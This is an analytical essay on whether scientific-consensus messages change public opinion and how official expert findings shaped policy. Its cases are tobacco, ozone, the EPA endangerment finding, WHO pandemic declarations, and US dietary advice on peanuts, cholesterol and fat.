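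Kahan's older objection is that people decide who counts as an expert partly by whose side that person is on. Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman tested this in work summarised in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*. They sorted participants by outlook, from egalitarian and communitarian to hierarchical and individualistic. According to Pacific Standard, they introduced a fictional scientist with listed credentials, who took one side or the other on climate change, nuclear waste or the carrying of concealed handguns. Participants were more inclined to accept the scientist as an expert when the position matched the one common among people with their values.

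News of a consensus did not drive political groups further apart in the large experiments, although it should have if people treat all scientific evidence this way. American conservatives raised their estimates of the consensus more than liberals did, and in the 27 countries people on the right and people with little trust in climate scientists also moved more. These groups had started lower and had more room to move. Kahan cites one study in which a consensus message backfired among Americans with strong free-market views, but van der Linden and colleagues note that the same researchers did not find this effect in a larger American sample.

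However, people can learn what scientists think without agreeing with them. In Kahan's reanalysis, the message raised perceived consensus by about 28 points among Republicans and 6 among Democrats. If perceived consensus moved both groups' beliefs at the same rate, Republicans should have changed their own views much more than Democrats, but they did not do so to any significant extent. The control group was small, so this alone is weak evidence. But the 2019 replication also found that conservatives' larger shift in perceived consensus barely carried through to their own beliefs. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that accepting a fact about scientists threatens a person's identity less than changing sides would. That explains why conservatives accept the figure, but it also means they can comfortably do so without changing their own views.

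Another possibility is reactance, the resistance people feel when they think someone is trying to make up their minds for them. Yanni Ma, Graham Dixon and Jay Hmielowski found no reactance to consensus messages on average, but found it among people who doubted climate change, especially Republicans. Van der Linden, Maibach and Leiserowitz tried to replicate this in a large national sample and rejected the finding in *Exposure to Scientific Consensus Does Not Cause Psychological Reactance* (2019). Reactance appeared again in a later experiment that combined both teams' procedures, particularly among Republicans and people who do not accept human-caused climate change.

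Consensus messages can still persuade people on average even if they annoy some readers. A pooled analysis of 20 experiments with 19,200 participants found that consensus messages had a small positive effect on climate attitudes, about 0.09 standard deviations, with no significant difference by party. Readers who resent the message may still move slightly towards it, or there may be too few of them to reverse the average effect.

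Outside an experiment, people also hear that experts do not agree. In *The gateway (mis)belief model*, Logemann, Rode and colleagues (2025) reanalysed two American experiments, with 207 and 755 participants, in which people saw misinformation about climate change. The misinformation lowered perceived consensus and, through the associated beliefs, support for action, although only the larger experiment showed clear indirect effects. Experiments that test a single message in isolation may therefore overstate what a campaign can achieve against organised opposition. In *Reply to 'Culture versus cognition is a false dilemma'*, Kahan and Carpenter note that van der Linden and colleagues agree with them that more field studies are needed.

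### When experts only partly agree

Consensus messages can also shift opinion on vaccines, genetically modified food and, according to *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026), some uses of AI. But few questions have the 97% agreement that made the climate message effective. A 65% majority might persuade people that most experts support a claim, or it might draw attention to the 35% who do not.

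How much such a majority *should* persuade depends on how independent the experts are. The 100 experts described earlier each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If they judge independently, each expert in the majority's lead multiplies the odds that the majority is right by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A split of 65 to 35 is a lead of 30, so it multiplies the odds by 1.5³⁰, or nearly 200,000. If their errors are correlated at 0.2, as in the earlier example, they are worth only about five independent experts. The same split is then worth roughly three experts against two and multiplies the odds by just 1.5, which should move someone who started at 50% only to 60%. A split of 97 to 3 would be worth about five against none and should move that person to 88%.

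An experiment published in 2026 tested how 1,634 Americans responded to messages about support for nuclear energy, including one reporting a moderate majority among scientists. Some participants read that 65% of scientists support expanding nuclear energy in the United States, a figure from a 2015 survey. Others read what share of their own party, or of the opposing party, supported expansion. All participants estimated the relevant share before and after reading the message, then answered questions about science and nuclear energy.

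The results supported the first link of the gateway model. People who read about scientists revised their estimates upwards by about 9 points more than people who read about a party. More conservative participants revised less, the reverse of the usual pattern for climate change. Reading about one's own party was associated with lower estimates of support, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Some participants may have learned that their party was less keen on nuclear power than they had thought. Calling the technology "atomic" rather than "nuclear" did not change attitudes towards it, but was associated with lower trust in scientists.

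The later links in the model did not work as predicted. Where the scientists' message raised perceived consensus, the increase was associated with less favourable views of nuclear energy, less interest in science and less trust in scientists. The researchers suggest that people feel bad when they discover a gap in their knowledge. They also report a positive association between revised estimates and attitudes, but their test appears to show only that people who revised by different amounts had different attitudes, not whether larger revisions went with more favourable ones.

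A simpler explanation for the negative result is that people already suspicious of nuclear power, or of scientists, started with low estimates, which had the furthest to rise. These people would revise their estimates a lot and report unfavourable attitudes even if the message had no effect on those attitudes. The researchers cannot rule this out, because they measured attitudes only after the message and had no control group that read nothing about anyone's support. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that hearing the 65% figure turns people against nuclear power, though it is good evidence that they will accept the figure.

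The nuclear message also reports support for a recommendation, whereas the climate message reports a finding, so a reader could accept the 65% figure and still reasonably oppose new reactors.

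## How official findings became policy on tobacco, ozone, climate and pandemics

Telling people that experts agree barely changes how many of them support a policy. Yet governments have passed laws, ordered vaccines and closed schools soon after an official body made a statement, so statements must affect policy more directly than through public opinion. They can do so in at least four ways. A law or contract can attach legal consequences to a statement, as OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once did for a declaration of AGI. A statement can put a neglected problem on the political agenda, so that legislators have to respond somehow. It can help officials who already wanted to act but needed someone else's authority to justify an unpopular decision. And a profession can adopt it as a standard, so that its members change what they do without any new law.

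An official statement can easily get too much credit for a policy, because whatever prompted the statement may also have prompted the policy. Sox's *Effectiveness Research and Changing Physician Practice Patterns* describes checks that the physician Harvey Fineberg devised for a similar problem in medicine. To show that a clinical trial changed what doctors do, a researcher needs to know whether practice was already changing, whether doctors had heard of the result, whether the result called for a change, and whether the change came afterwards. Only 10 of the 28 studies Fineberg examined had enough information to judge, and only two of those gave strong evidence of an effect.

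### Doctors and the NIH statements

The best measurements come from the professional route. The NIH hoped that doctors would treat its panels' consensus statements as a standard of good care. Jacqueline Kosecoff and colleagues at the research organisation RAND tested this in 1987, using the records of 2,770 patients at ten hospitals in Washington state. They checked how often doctors did what four of the conferences had recommended, in each of the two years before the conference and in a year-long period after it. Sox gives the results for four of the recommendations:

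| Recommendation | Two years before | One year before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the breast and nearby lymph nodes in early breast cancer | 74% | 79% | 84% |
| Test breast tumours for oestrogen receptors | 54% | 78% | 86% |
| Offer low-risk women a trial of labour after an earlier caesarean | 6% | 11% | 29% |
| X-ray the heart's arteries in patients admitted with unstable angina | 14% | 29% | 24% |

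Only the receptor test showed a statistically significant rise after the conference. Even that result is doubtful, because the researchers compared the later period with both earlier years combined. Use of the test had already risen by 24 points between those two years, and it rose by only 8 more after the panel reported. Doctors had evidently started to adopt it without the NIH's help. (The slowdown does not mean the conference did harm, since a test that 78% of patients already get has little room left to spread.)

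Across all the recommendations studied, compliance was improving before the conferences and improved more slowly afterwards. It was still below 50% on 6 of 11 criteria in the later period. The conferences had been moderately successful at reaching the right doctors, so ignorance was only part of the problem. Sox lists other things that affect whether doctors change, including how hard a new method is to learn, whether respected colleagues use it, and who gets paid more or less, none of which an NIH panel controlled.

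These doctors would probably have practised much as they did without the statements. The study cannot rule out slower effects, for example on medical students, and it covers only four conferences in one state.

### Smoking after 1964

On 11 January 1964 the US Surgeon General, Luther Terry, released *Smoking and Health*, a report by a committee of ten outside experts. They concluded that cigarette smoking causes lung cancer in men and is dangerous enough to warrant "appropriate remedial action", but did not specify the action. Terry had let the tobacco industry object to candidates for the committee and had excluded anyone who had already taken a public position on smoking, which made the findings hard to dismiss as the work of campaigners.

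British and American researchers had already published strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer in 1950, and Terry's predecessor, Leroy Burney, had said in 1957 and 1959 that the evidence pointed to smoking as a cause. Congress passed no law in response to Burney, but in 1964 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, was ready to act. Within about a week of Terry's announcement, it proposed requiring health warnings on cigarette packs and in advertisements.

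Congress then took over the matter with a 1965 labelling law, which required packs to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health" from January 1966. The law also barred the commission from requiring warnings in advertisements until mid-1969, which suited the cigarette companies. Terry's report had forced Congress to deal with smoking but did not determine how, and the law was weaker than the rule the commission had planned.

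Americans' beliefs about smoking changed faster than their habits. In Gallup polls, the share who believed that smoking causes cancer rose from 44% in 1958 to 78% in 1968. Cigarette consumption per adult fell by about 3% in 1964 but had regained more than half of that by 1966. It fell again in the late 1960s, when broadcasters had to give free airtime to anti-smoking messages, and rose slightly after January 1971, when cigarette advertisements and most of the free messages went off the air. About 42% of adults smoked in 1965, 33% in 1980 and 25% in 1990. Taxes, indoor smoking bans and the nicotine in cigarettes all affected this decline, so it is impossible to say how much of it resulted from the Surgeon General's 1964 report.

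The report does better on Fineberg's first check than the NIH statements did. Cigarette consumption per adult had climbed for most of the century and peaked in 1963, so it was not already in a long decline when the report appeared in 1964. But the United States would probably have reached the same point a few years later without Terry's committee, because the Royal College of Physicians in London had published a similar verdict in 1962 and the evidence kept accumulating. The report's most likely effect was to make regulation happen sooner.

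### "Emergency" and "pandemic" in 2020

Two World Health Organization (WHO) announcements about COVID-19 allow a rough comparison between a declaration with legal effect and a change of wording. Under the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, the WHO's director-general can declare a public health emergency of international concern. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus did so on 30 January 2020, when there were 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China. On 11 March, with about 118,000 cases in 114 countries, Tedros called the outbreak a pandemic. The regulations did not then contain that word, so using it had no legal effect. Tedros told reporters that the new description did not change what countries should do.

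Even the January declaration required very little of governments. It allowed the director-general to issue temporary recommendations, which are only advisory, and let the WHO share information it might otherwise have had to keep confidential. The WHO's emergency committee did not recommend travel restrictions, but a few days later the United States barred most foreign travellers arriving from China.

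The committee also said in January that countries could still interrupt the spread if they found cases early, isolated them and traced their contacts. Most countries did not try. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness & Response's *COVID-19* (2021), a review requested by WHO member states, calls February 2020 "a lost month". The panel concluded that governments held back partly because they did not grasp the threat and partly because waiting seemed less costly than acting on uncertain evidence. Many officials apparently did not realise that the January declaration was the WHO's highest level of alarm.

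Ma, Mishra and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between time to a high COVID-19 response level*, tracked when governments responded, using an index from 0 to 100 that combines measures such as closing schools, cancelling events and restricting travel. Of 148 countries, 6 had taken some measure before 13 January 2020, 74 more started by 12 February, and another 45 by 11 March, when the WHO called the outbreak a pandemic. Only 23 waited until after that announcement. But early measures were mostly light, and apart from a few Asian countries such as Singapore and Japan, most countries reached a high level on the index only after 11 March. Ma and colleagues concluded that the announcement "triggered countries to act more aggressively". *Lessons Learnt From the COVID-19 Pandemic* similarly argues that the rest of the world "woke up" only in mid-March.

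The timing is suggestive but does not establish that conclusion on its own. Every government heard the announcement on the same day, so there is no comparison group of countries that had not heard it. Italy had locked down its whole population two days earlier, hospitals were filling, and governments were copying one another. The independent panel's account of the same weeks mentions the announcement together with rising cases at home and reports from abroad.

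Governments seem to have been reacting to events abroad as well as to their own outbreaks. Countries whose outbreaks started between 13 January and 12 February took a median of 25 days from their first reported case to a score above 80, while those whose outbreaks started after 11 March took 9.5 days. The WHO's announcement could have led the later group to act faster, but Italy's example would produce the same pattern.

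The announcement probably helped mainly by making restrictions easier for governments to defend. By 11 March, 125 of the 148 governments had already taken some action, and many had advisers pressing them to do more. A minister who closed schools on 5 March had to defend the decision alone, but by 15 March ministers had to defend keeping them open. Without the announcement, most of these governments would probably have acted anyway as their hospitals filled, but perhaps some days later, which has a large effect when an epidemic doubles every few days.

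The January declaration, by contrast, came when early action could have achieved much more. It used an unfamiliar phrase and left governments free to wait. This made it weak as a law, and it seems to have failed as an alarm for much the same reason.

### The influenza declaration of 2009

The word "pandemic" had more practical effect in 2009, when a new strain of H1N1 influenza spread from North America. The WHO declared an international emergency on 25 April, then raised its influenza alert from phase 3 to phase 4 on 27 April and to phase 5 on 29 April, according to a timeline in IP-Watch's *Committee Examines Undue Influence, Coordination in WHO Avian Flu Response* (2010). On 11 June the director-general, Margaret Chan, declared a pandemic. Several governments had already signed "sleeping contracts" with vaccine makers, which would take effect in a pandemic.

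The virus turned out milder than planners had feared, leaving governments with vaccine they did not need. *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"* (Cohen and Carter, 2010), an investigation by the medical journal BMJ and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, examined ties between WHO advisers and drug companies. An accompanying editorial, *Conflicts of interest and pandemic flu*, criticised the WHO for keeping secret the names of the 16 emergency committee members who had advised Chan, and blamed the pandemic declaration for triggering costly vaccine contracts around the world. *Possible WHO Industry Conflict on Pandemic Flu Under Investigation* (IP-Watch, 2010) reported that a draft resolution of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly made the same charge.

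The charge about contracts is at best partly right. Scientific American's *Flu experts rebut conflict claims* points out that Britain, France, Canada and several other countries had placed large orders weeks before the declaration on 11 June, so it could not have caused those orders. The declaration may still have activated older agreements, sometimes in the same countries.

The amount of leftover vaccine also depended on the terms of the contracts. Britain ordered 132 million doses from Baxter and GlaxoSmithKline. When it became clear that fewer were needed, the government could use a break clause in the Baxter contract but had none with GlaxoSmithKline, Williams reported in the magazine Public Finance. The official review, *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010), recommended that future agreements let the government change the quantity. A contract that a single announcement can activate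 needs a way to reduce or cancel the order if the announcement proves too alarming.

The WHO replied that it had kept the committee members' names secret to protect them from outside pressure, and that it would publish the names and any competing interests after the pandemic. Its spokesman, Gregory Hartl, said that advisers declare their interests and withdraw from discussions if necessary. This is a weak defence because nobody outside the WHO could check whether they had done so. In her letter to the BMJ, printed in IP-Watch's *WHO's Chan Responds to Allegations of Misconduct on Flu Pandemic* (2010), Chan noted the editorial's concession that the mildness of the virus had almost certainly contributed to the criticism.

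Hartl had a stronger case when he insisted that H1N1 was a pandemic, because it was a new virus to which few people were immune and it had spread rapidly around the world. But those criteria don't cover how ill people get, so a government that took "pandemic" to mean "very deadly" and bought vaccine on that basis was acting on a claim about severity that the criteria did not support.

WHO member states have since defined a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alert, in changes to the health regulations that took effect on 19 September 2025. *World Health Assembly agreement reached* (2024), from the WHO's regional office for the Americas (PAHO), presents the new level as a way to trigger more effective international collaboration. The outbreak must already be an international emergency and be caused by a communicable disease. It must have spread widely, or be at high risk of doing so, and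 it must be overwhelming health systems and seriously disrupting society or the economy, or be at high risk of doing both. It must also require a rapid response across whole governments. Unlike the 2009 criteria, this definition covers severity.

The new level may do less to speed up responses. Member states rejected a proposal for an early alert below the level of an international emergency, although governments lost the most time in January and February 2020. A higher alert could even encourage governments to wait for it before acting. Eleven countries, including the United States, Germany and Canada, rejected the amendments, though most said they only needed parliamentary approval first.

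### The endangerment finding and its repeal

American climate law had a much stronger legal trigger. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set standards for pollutants from new vehicles if it judges that they contribute to air pollution that endangers public health or welfare. Environmental groups asked the agency in 1999 to regulate greenhouse gases on this basis, and it refused. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the act, and that the agency had to decide whether they were dangerous or give a scientific reason for not deciding (Mondaq, *The Future of Climate Change Regulation and Litigation After EPA's Repeal*).

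In December 2009 the EPA found that six greenhouse gases endanger health and welfare. This endangerment finding contained nothing new to climate scientists, but it obliged the agency to regulate emissions from new cars. The agency later made similar findings for power plants and for oil and gas facilities. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected challenges to the 2009 finding in 2012 and 2023.

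Without the finding, the agency would have had no such duty. Whether it made the finding depended on who was in office as well as on the science. In December 2007, under President George W. Bush, EPA staff emailed a draft finding of endangerment to the White House, where officials declined to open it. A new president took office within the next two years, while the science changed little.

Under President Donald Trump, the EPA proposed in August 2025 to repeal the finding, arguing partly that climate science was too uncertain. It relied on a report by five outside scientists the Department of Energy had recruited. A federal court ruled in January 2026 that the department had broken the law on open meetings, open records and balanced membership when it set up the group. The EPA had dropped the scientific argument by the time it published the repeal in February, according to *Eliminating the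 Foundation* (2026), an analysis by Harvard Law School's environmental law programme.

The final rule rests on other grounds. The EPA now argues that the act covers only pollutants with direct local or regional effects, that emissions from new American vehicles are too small to endanger anyone, and that regulating them is costly and futile. The rule also abolished every federal greenhouse gas standard for motor vehicles and engines (Jones Day, *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding*, 2026). The rule took effect on 20 April.

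The EPA's repeal of the endangerment finding was a legal reversal more than a scientific one. In the end, the agency did not rely on a claim that climate science was too uncertain to establish the danger. Someone who hears only that the EPA "repealed the endangerment finding" could easily think that its scientists had changed their minds.

Health groups and 18 young people sued on the day the EPA published the repeal. An association of electric transport companies sued two days later, and 24 states, joined by about a dozen cities and counties, sued in March. *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process* (Chemnick, 2026) reported another suit in June over the agency's procedure. The challengers say the EPA replaced its technical analysis after the public could no longer comment on it.

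The case has moved slowly. In April the D.C. Circuit set deadlines for preliminary motions and declined to schedule the main arguments until it had dealt with them, according to Menton's *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (2026). On 29 July most of the challengers asked the court to pause the case for 30 days so that the EPA could redo its analysis. By mid-August the court had still not set a timetable for the main arguments, as Watts Up With That? complained in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026). Menton and Watts Up With That? both support the repeal, and Menton suspects the challengers of trying to delay the case until a new president takes office in 2029. The challengers' stated reason for requesting the pause is that nobody had a chance to examine the new analysis.

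The outcome matters beyond cars. Harvard EELP warns that if the courts accept that the act does not cover greenhouse gases, no future administration could use it to regulate them, whatever scientists find. The repeal might also expose companies to lawsuits that federal regulation has so far prevented. A legal trigger is the strongest of the four routes while it lasts, but it also gives opponents a single document they can try to have repealed, which the 1964 report on smoking did not.

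### Why ozone moved faster than climate

Governments acted faster on the ozone layer than on climate change, although experts agreed more about climate change. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, release chlorine high in the atmosphere, where it destroys the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe thinning of the ozone layer over Antarctica every spring, which nobody had predicted. Researchers disagreed about whether chlorine, solar activity or air currents were responsible.

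Scientists were still arguing about the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole when two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987 and agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. About two weeks later, scientists who had flown instruments into the hole announced that ozone was lowest where a form of chlorine was highest. Most of them now accepted that CFCs were to blame.

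The ozone negotiators had Molina and Rowland's general theory, which years of laboratory work supported, and a 1986 international assessment of it. But they agreed on large cuts before anyone knew what had caused the most alarming observation, the Antarctic ozone hole. On climate, governments have had IPCC assessments since 1990 and a treaty since 1992, and scientific agreement has become overwhelming. Yet global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60% higher than in 1990.

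The obvious rival explanation is cost. CFCs were a small part of the economy, whereas fossil fuels supply about four-fifths of the world's energy. American officials calculated that the skin cancers avoided would be worth far more than replacing CFCs would cost. Substitutes for CFCs were also closer to being ready, and there were few producers to persuade. The American company DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. It began supporting international limits in 1986, when it could expect to sell the replacements. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so a country gained little by refusing to join.

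Two treaties are too few to show how much each of these differences mattered, but comparisons within each problem are useful. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, when manufacturers could easily switch to other propellants, and left refrigerators and foams largely unregulated for another decade. A kilogram of CFC does the same damage whichever product it comes from, so the difference must have had a cause other than the science, and the price of switching can explain it.

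Later findings made the ozone treaty stricter. The treaty requires its members to review the limits at least every four years in the light of new evidence. A panel organised by NASA reported in March 1988 that ozone was declining over the northern hemisphere too, and DuPont promised within days to stop making CFCs. In 1990 governments replaced the treaty's 50% cut in CFCs with a phase-out by 2000, and two years later they brought the date forward to 1996 for rich countries. The original cuts would not have been enough to let the ozone layer recover, so without the new evidence the treaty would probably have failed.

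The makers of refrigerators and air conditioners largely replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to cut HFCs by more than 80% over the following three decades. Governments have heard the same scientific case for cutting carbon dioxide since 1990, but HFCs are easier to cut because they have few producers and ready substitutes.

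## Dietary advice that was widely adopted and later withdrawn

Official bodies in the United States issued advice on peanuts, cholesterol and fat based on thin evidence. Many people followed it, and the same bodies later dropped or rewrote it, whereas the findings behind the rules on smoking and CFCs have held up. The dietary cases differ in how long the change took and how wrong the advice turned out to be.

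### Peanuts

In the 1990s, doctors saw food allergies becoming more common and did not know why. In one study, parents of children with peanut allergy were more likely than other parents to report eating peanuts during pregnancy or giving them to the child early. A large study in New Zealand linked early solid food to eczema, which often occurs with food allergy. In 1999, European medical societies used this indirect evidence to recommend that high-risk infants avoid peanuts until the age of five months, according to *Recent advances in understanding and preventing peanut and tree nut hypersensitivity* (Kusari, Han and Eichenfield, 2018).

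The study of parents had an obvious weakness, because a mother whose child has an allergy may search her memory harder than other mothers do. Suppose that 40% of mothers in each group gave peanuts early, and that 90% of those mothers remember it if their child has an allergy, but only 60% do if not. The researchers would then record early peanuts for 36% of the allergic children and 24% of the rest, even if peanuts had no effect on allergies.

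In 2000, the American Academy of Pediatrics went much further than the Europeans and told parents to keep peanuts from high-risk infants, meaning those with an allergic parent or sibling, until age three. Kusari and colleagues note that this age came from expert consensus, not clinical evidence. The academy reasoned that avoiding peanuts was unlikely to do harm because children can be well nourished without them. It had not considered the possibility that avoidance might itself lead to allergy.

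The AAP withdrew the advice in January 2008. Its new report, *Effects of early nutritional interventions on the development of atopic disease* (2008), found little evidence that delaying solid foods beyond four to six months prevents allergies. The report called the earlier recommendations "provisional", although *What is causing the rise in food allergy?* quotes the academy as saying that breastfeeding mothers "should eliminate peanuts and tree nuts". The Lawrence Journal-World's *Parents get reprieve on children's allergies* reported at the time that some parents had blamed themselves when their children developed allergies. The withdrawn claim had never had good support, but the academy did not yet tell parents to feed their babies peanuts, because nobody had shown that this would help.

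British researchers had found peanut allergy to be ten times as common among Jewish children in Britain as among Israeli children of similar ancestry. British babies rarely ate peanuts in their first year, while Israeli babies usually started at about seven months, often with a puffed maize and peanut snack called Bamba. This suggested that eating peanuts early might help prevent the allergy, but the two countries differ in many other ways, so the researchers ran a randomised trial, Learning Early about Peanut Allergy (LEAP).

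*Randomized Trial of Peanut Consumption in Infants at Risk for Peanut Allergy* (Du Toit, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) reports on 640 infants between 4 and 11 months old who had severe eczema, egg allergy or both. The researchers gave each infant a skin-prick test for peanut and excluded those who reacted strongly. They then randomly assigned the infants either to avoid peanuts until age five or to eat at least 6 grams of peanut protein a week. Among children whose skin test had been negative, 13.7% of those who avoided peanuts had a peanut allergy at age five, compared with 1.9% of those who ate them. Among children with a mildly positive test, the figures were 35.3% and 10.6%.

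These figures count every child in their assigned group, including seven who reacted to peanut at the start and never ate it. Parents knew which group their child was in, but their expectations can hardly explain the result, because doctors tested nearly all the children at age five by feeding them peanut. For both groups together, *Prevention of Food Allergy* calculates that about seven such infants would need to eat peanut to prevent one allergy.

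In 2017, the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases recommended that infants with severe eczema or egg allergy start on peanuts as early as four to six months, after allergy tests where needed. Its panel rated the evidence only "moderate", mainly because it came from a single trial.

Practice had been slow to change even after the 2008 withdrawal. In the 2010 United Kingdom Infant Feeding Survey, 45% of mothers of babies aged eight to ten months avoided giving them some foods. Nuts were the food most often avoided, and fear of allergy was the most common reason. A 2012 survey, *What are the beliefs of pediatricians and dietitians regarding complementary food introduction*, found that paediatricians in British Columbia were still more likely than dietitians to recommend delaying particular foods.

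Peanut allergy diagnoses have fallen since the advice changed. *Guidelines for Early Food Introduction and Patterns of Food Allergy* (2025), a study led by Stanislaw Gabryszewski, used the records of American children up to age three. Doctors diagnosed peanut allergy in 0.79% of those who entered the study before the first early-feeding guidelines and in 0.45% of those who entered around or after the 2017 guidance. But the share of children allergic only to other foods, calculated from the same figures, also fell, from 0.67% to 0.48%. Perhaps parents introduced other foods earlier too, or doctors changed how they diagnose allergies. Some of the drop in peanut allergy may have the same cause. A commentary quoted by HCPLive (2025) adds that the medical practices in the study may not represent the whole country.

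Egg allergy also became less common in Australia after a 2016 guideline recommended peanuts and eggs for all infants in their first year. Its prevalence was 7.6%, down from 9.2% about a decade earlier, according to *The Long Arc of Recommendations to Prevent Peanut and Egg Allergies* (Lin, 2026). Allergic babies who try these foods earlier will also react earlier, so the increase in *Rising trends in infant ER encounters for food-induced allergic reactions* need not be evidence against early introduction. British officials are only now reviewing their advice on weaning, according to *Can introducing peanut earlier help prevent food allergy?* (Natasha Allergy Research Foundation, 2026).

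The advice of 2000 probably caused some allergies, but the LEAP figures overstate how many. The paediatrician Aaron Carroll wrote that expert advice caused more allergies than if the experts "had remained quiet", according to AcademyHealth, the research association he heads. Self-reported peanut allergy among American children rose from 0.4% in 1997 to 1.4% in 2008, but food allergies were already becoming more common before 2000, which is why the academy gave advice. LEAP also compared avoidance with deliberate weekly feeding, which few parents would have tried even if the academy had said nothing.

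### Cholesterol

In 1968, the American Heart Association advised everyone to eat less than 300 milligrams of cholesterol a day and no more than three egg yolks a week. It reasoned that cholesterol in food raises cholesterol in the blood, which raises the risk of heart disease. The link between blood cholesterol and heart disease has strong support, but the link between dietary cholesterol and blood cholesterol turned out to be much weaker than it looked.

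McNamara (2015), in *The Fifty Year Rehabilitation of the Egg*, reviews the original evidence. Some of it came from rabbits, which are unusually sensitive to dietary cholesterol, and some from people who ate as many as six eggs a day. Surveys linked high-cholesterol diets to heart disease, but foods rich in cholesterol are often rich in saturated fat too, and the early analyses did not separate the two. McNamara ran the egg industry's nutrition centre, which is a reason for caution about the paper's enthusiasm for eggs, but its criticism of the early research has support elsewhere. *Is There a Correlation between Dietary and Blood Cholesterol?* estimates that the diets in animal studies corresponded to at least 10,000 milligrams of cholesterol a day for a person, more than 30 times the recommended limit.

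McNamara could find no good explanation for the figure of 300, except that it was half of what Americans were then thought to eat. By 1995 it appeared in the advice of the heart association, a national cholesterol programme and the federal *Dietary Guidelines for Americans*, as well as on food labels. The organisations had aligned their numbers to avoid confusing the public. A shopper who kept seeing the same number might have assumed that several bodies had checked it, but their matching recommendations were about as much evidence for it as a single recommendation.

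People seem to have followed the advice. McNamara reports that egg consumption fell substantially after 1968 but omits the first step in Fineberg's checks, comparing the fall with the earlier trend.

A 1999 study of more than 117,000 men and women by Frank Hu and colleagues found no difference in heart disease between those who ate one egg a week and those who ate one a day. The American Heart Association dropped its limit on eggs in 2002 but kept its limit of 300 milligrams of cholesterol a day. The committee of scientists advising on the federal dietary guidelines did not abandon that limit until 2015. CNN (2015) noted that the change appeared on page 91 of the committee's 572-page report.

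The committee overstated its case. It said the evidence showed "no appreciable relationship" between cholesterol in food and in the blood, and that this agreed with a recent report by the heart association and the American College of Cardiology. But that report had said only that there was too little evidence to tell whether eating less cholesterol lowers LDL, the harmful kind. Even McNamara accepts that eggs raise blood cholesterol slightly. Williams (2015), then president of the American College of Cardiology, opposed the change in a letter, writing that there was "no scientific basis" for relaxing the limit.

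The guidelines that followed were less of a reversal than the news suggested. They set no numerical limit, but Food Politics' *Key excerpts from the Dietary Guidelines* says that people should still eat "as little dietary cholesterol as possible" within a healthy diet. Read literally, that advice is stricter than a limit of 300 milligrams.

### Fat and the obesity story

In 1977, a Senate committee chaired by George McGovern published dietary goals that included cutting fat from about 40% of calories to 30% and saturated fat to 10%. The first federal guidelines, in 1980, told Americans to avoid too much fat, saturated fat and cholesterol. Many people now believe this advice made Americans fat because they replaced fat with starch and sugar. *Making America Healthy Again Starts With Real Food* (2026), from the advocacy group Independent Women, blames the advice for the spread of ultra-processed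 food. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *New U.S. Dietary Recommendations to Correct Misunderstanding about Cholesterol, Not Fat* says Americans "listened" and mentions the claim that the government may have caused the obesity epidemic.

Advice to eat less fat could have caused the rise in obesity only if Americans ate less fat and gained weight as a result. In federal surveys, fat fell from about 36% of women's calories in the early 1970s to 33% in 1999–2000. But women also reported eating more in total, about 1,880 calories a day instead of 1,540. At nine calories per gram, their fat intake rose from about 62 grams a day to 68. Men's fat intake fell slightly, from about 100 grams to 95. Adult obesity doubled over the same period, from about 15% to 31%. Changes in the survey methods may account for some of the extra calories, but women, at least, do not seem to have cut back on fat.

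The Women's Health Initiative trial randomly assigned nearly 49,000 older American women either to intensive coaching in a low-fat diet or to their usual diet. The low-fat group weighed 1.9 kilograms less than the others after a year and 0.4 kilograms less after seven and a half years. Low-fat advice therefore did not make these women gain weight, though it hardly helped them lose any. It also did not significantly reduce heart disease, which the advice was originally meant to do.

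The Senate committee and the 1980 guidelines also told Americans to eat less sugar, so swapping butter for sweetened low-fat biscuits went against their advice. Still, food companies sold many such biscuits as healthy, and a "low-fat" label might have encouraged people to eat more of them. The trial cannot rule this out, because its participants had nutritionists to guide them.

Meanwhile, researchers found that the type of fat mattered more than the amount. In a 1997 study of about 80,000 American nurses, those who ate more fat overall did not have clearly more heart disease, but those who ate more unsaturated and less saturated fat had less. US dietary guidelines changed their advice from "low" to "moderate" total fat in 2000, and to 20% to 35% of calories in 2005. The key recommendations in the *2015-2020 Dietary Guidelines for Americans* (HHS and USDA, 2015) limit saturated fat to less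 than 10% of calories but do not limit total fat.

The case against saturated fat also has problems. The Dietary Guidelines Advisory Committee's *Appendix E-2.43* (2015) describes two large reviews that found no clear link between saturated fat and heart disease, one of them covering nearly 350,000 people. This is likely because people who eat less saturated fat must eat more of something else. Their risk falls if they switch to vegetable oils but may not if they switch to white bread, so a study that combines the two groups can find no link. *Dietary Fat Used to Be the Bad Guy* (2015), a summary for doctors, also warns that refined carbohydrates are no improvement on fat. The advice to cut all fat has not survived, but the narrower finding that replacing saturated fat with vegetable oils lowers risk has.

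### Why bodies advised early and withdrew late

The table compares the three cases.

| Advice | Issued | Major contrary study | Withdrawn or softened | Years until then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No peanuts before age three for high-risk infants | 2000 | 2015 | 2008 | 8 |
| Less than 300 mg of cholesterol a day | 1968 | 1999 | 2015 | 47 |
| No more than 30% of calories from fat | 1977 | 1997 | 2000–2005 | 23–28 |

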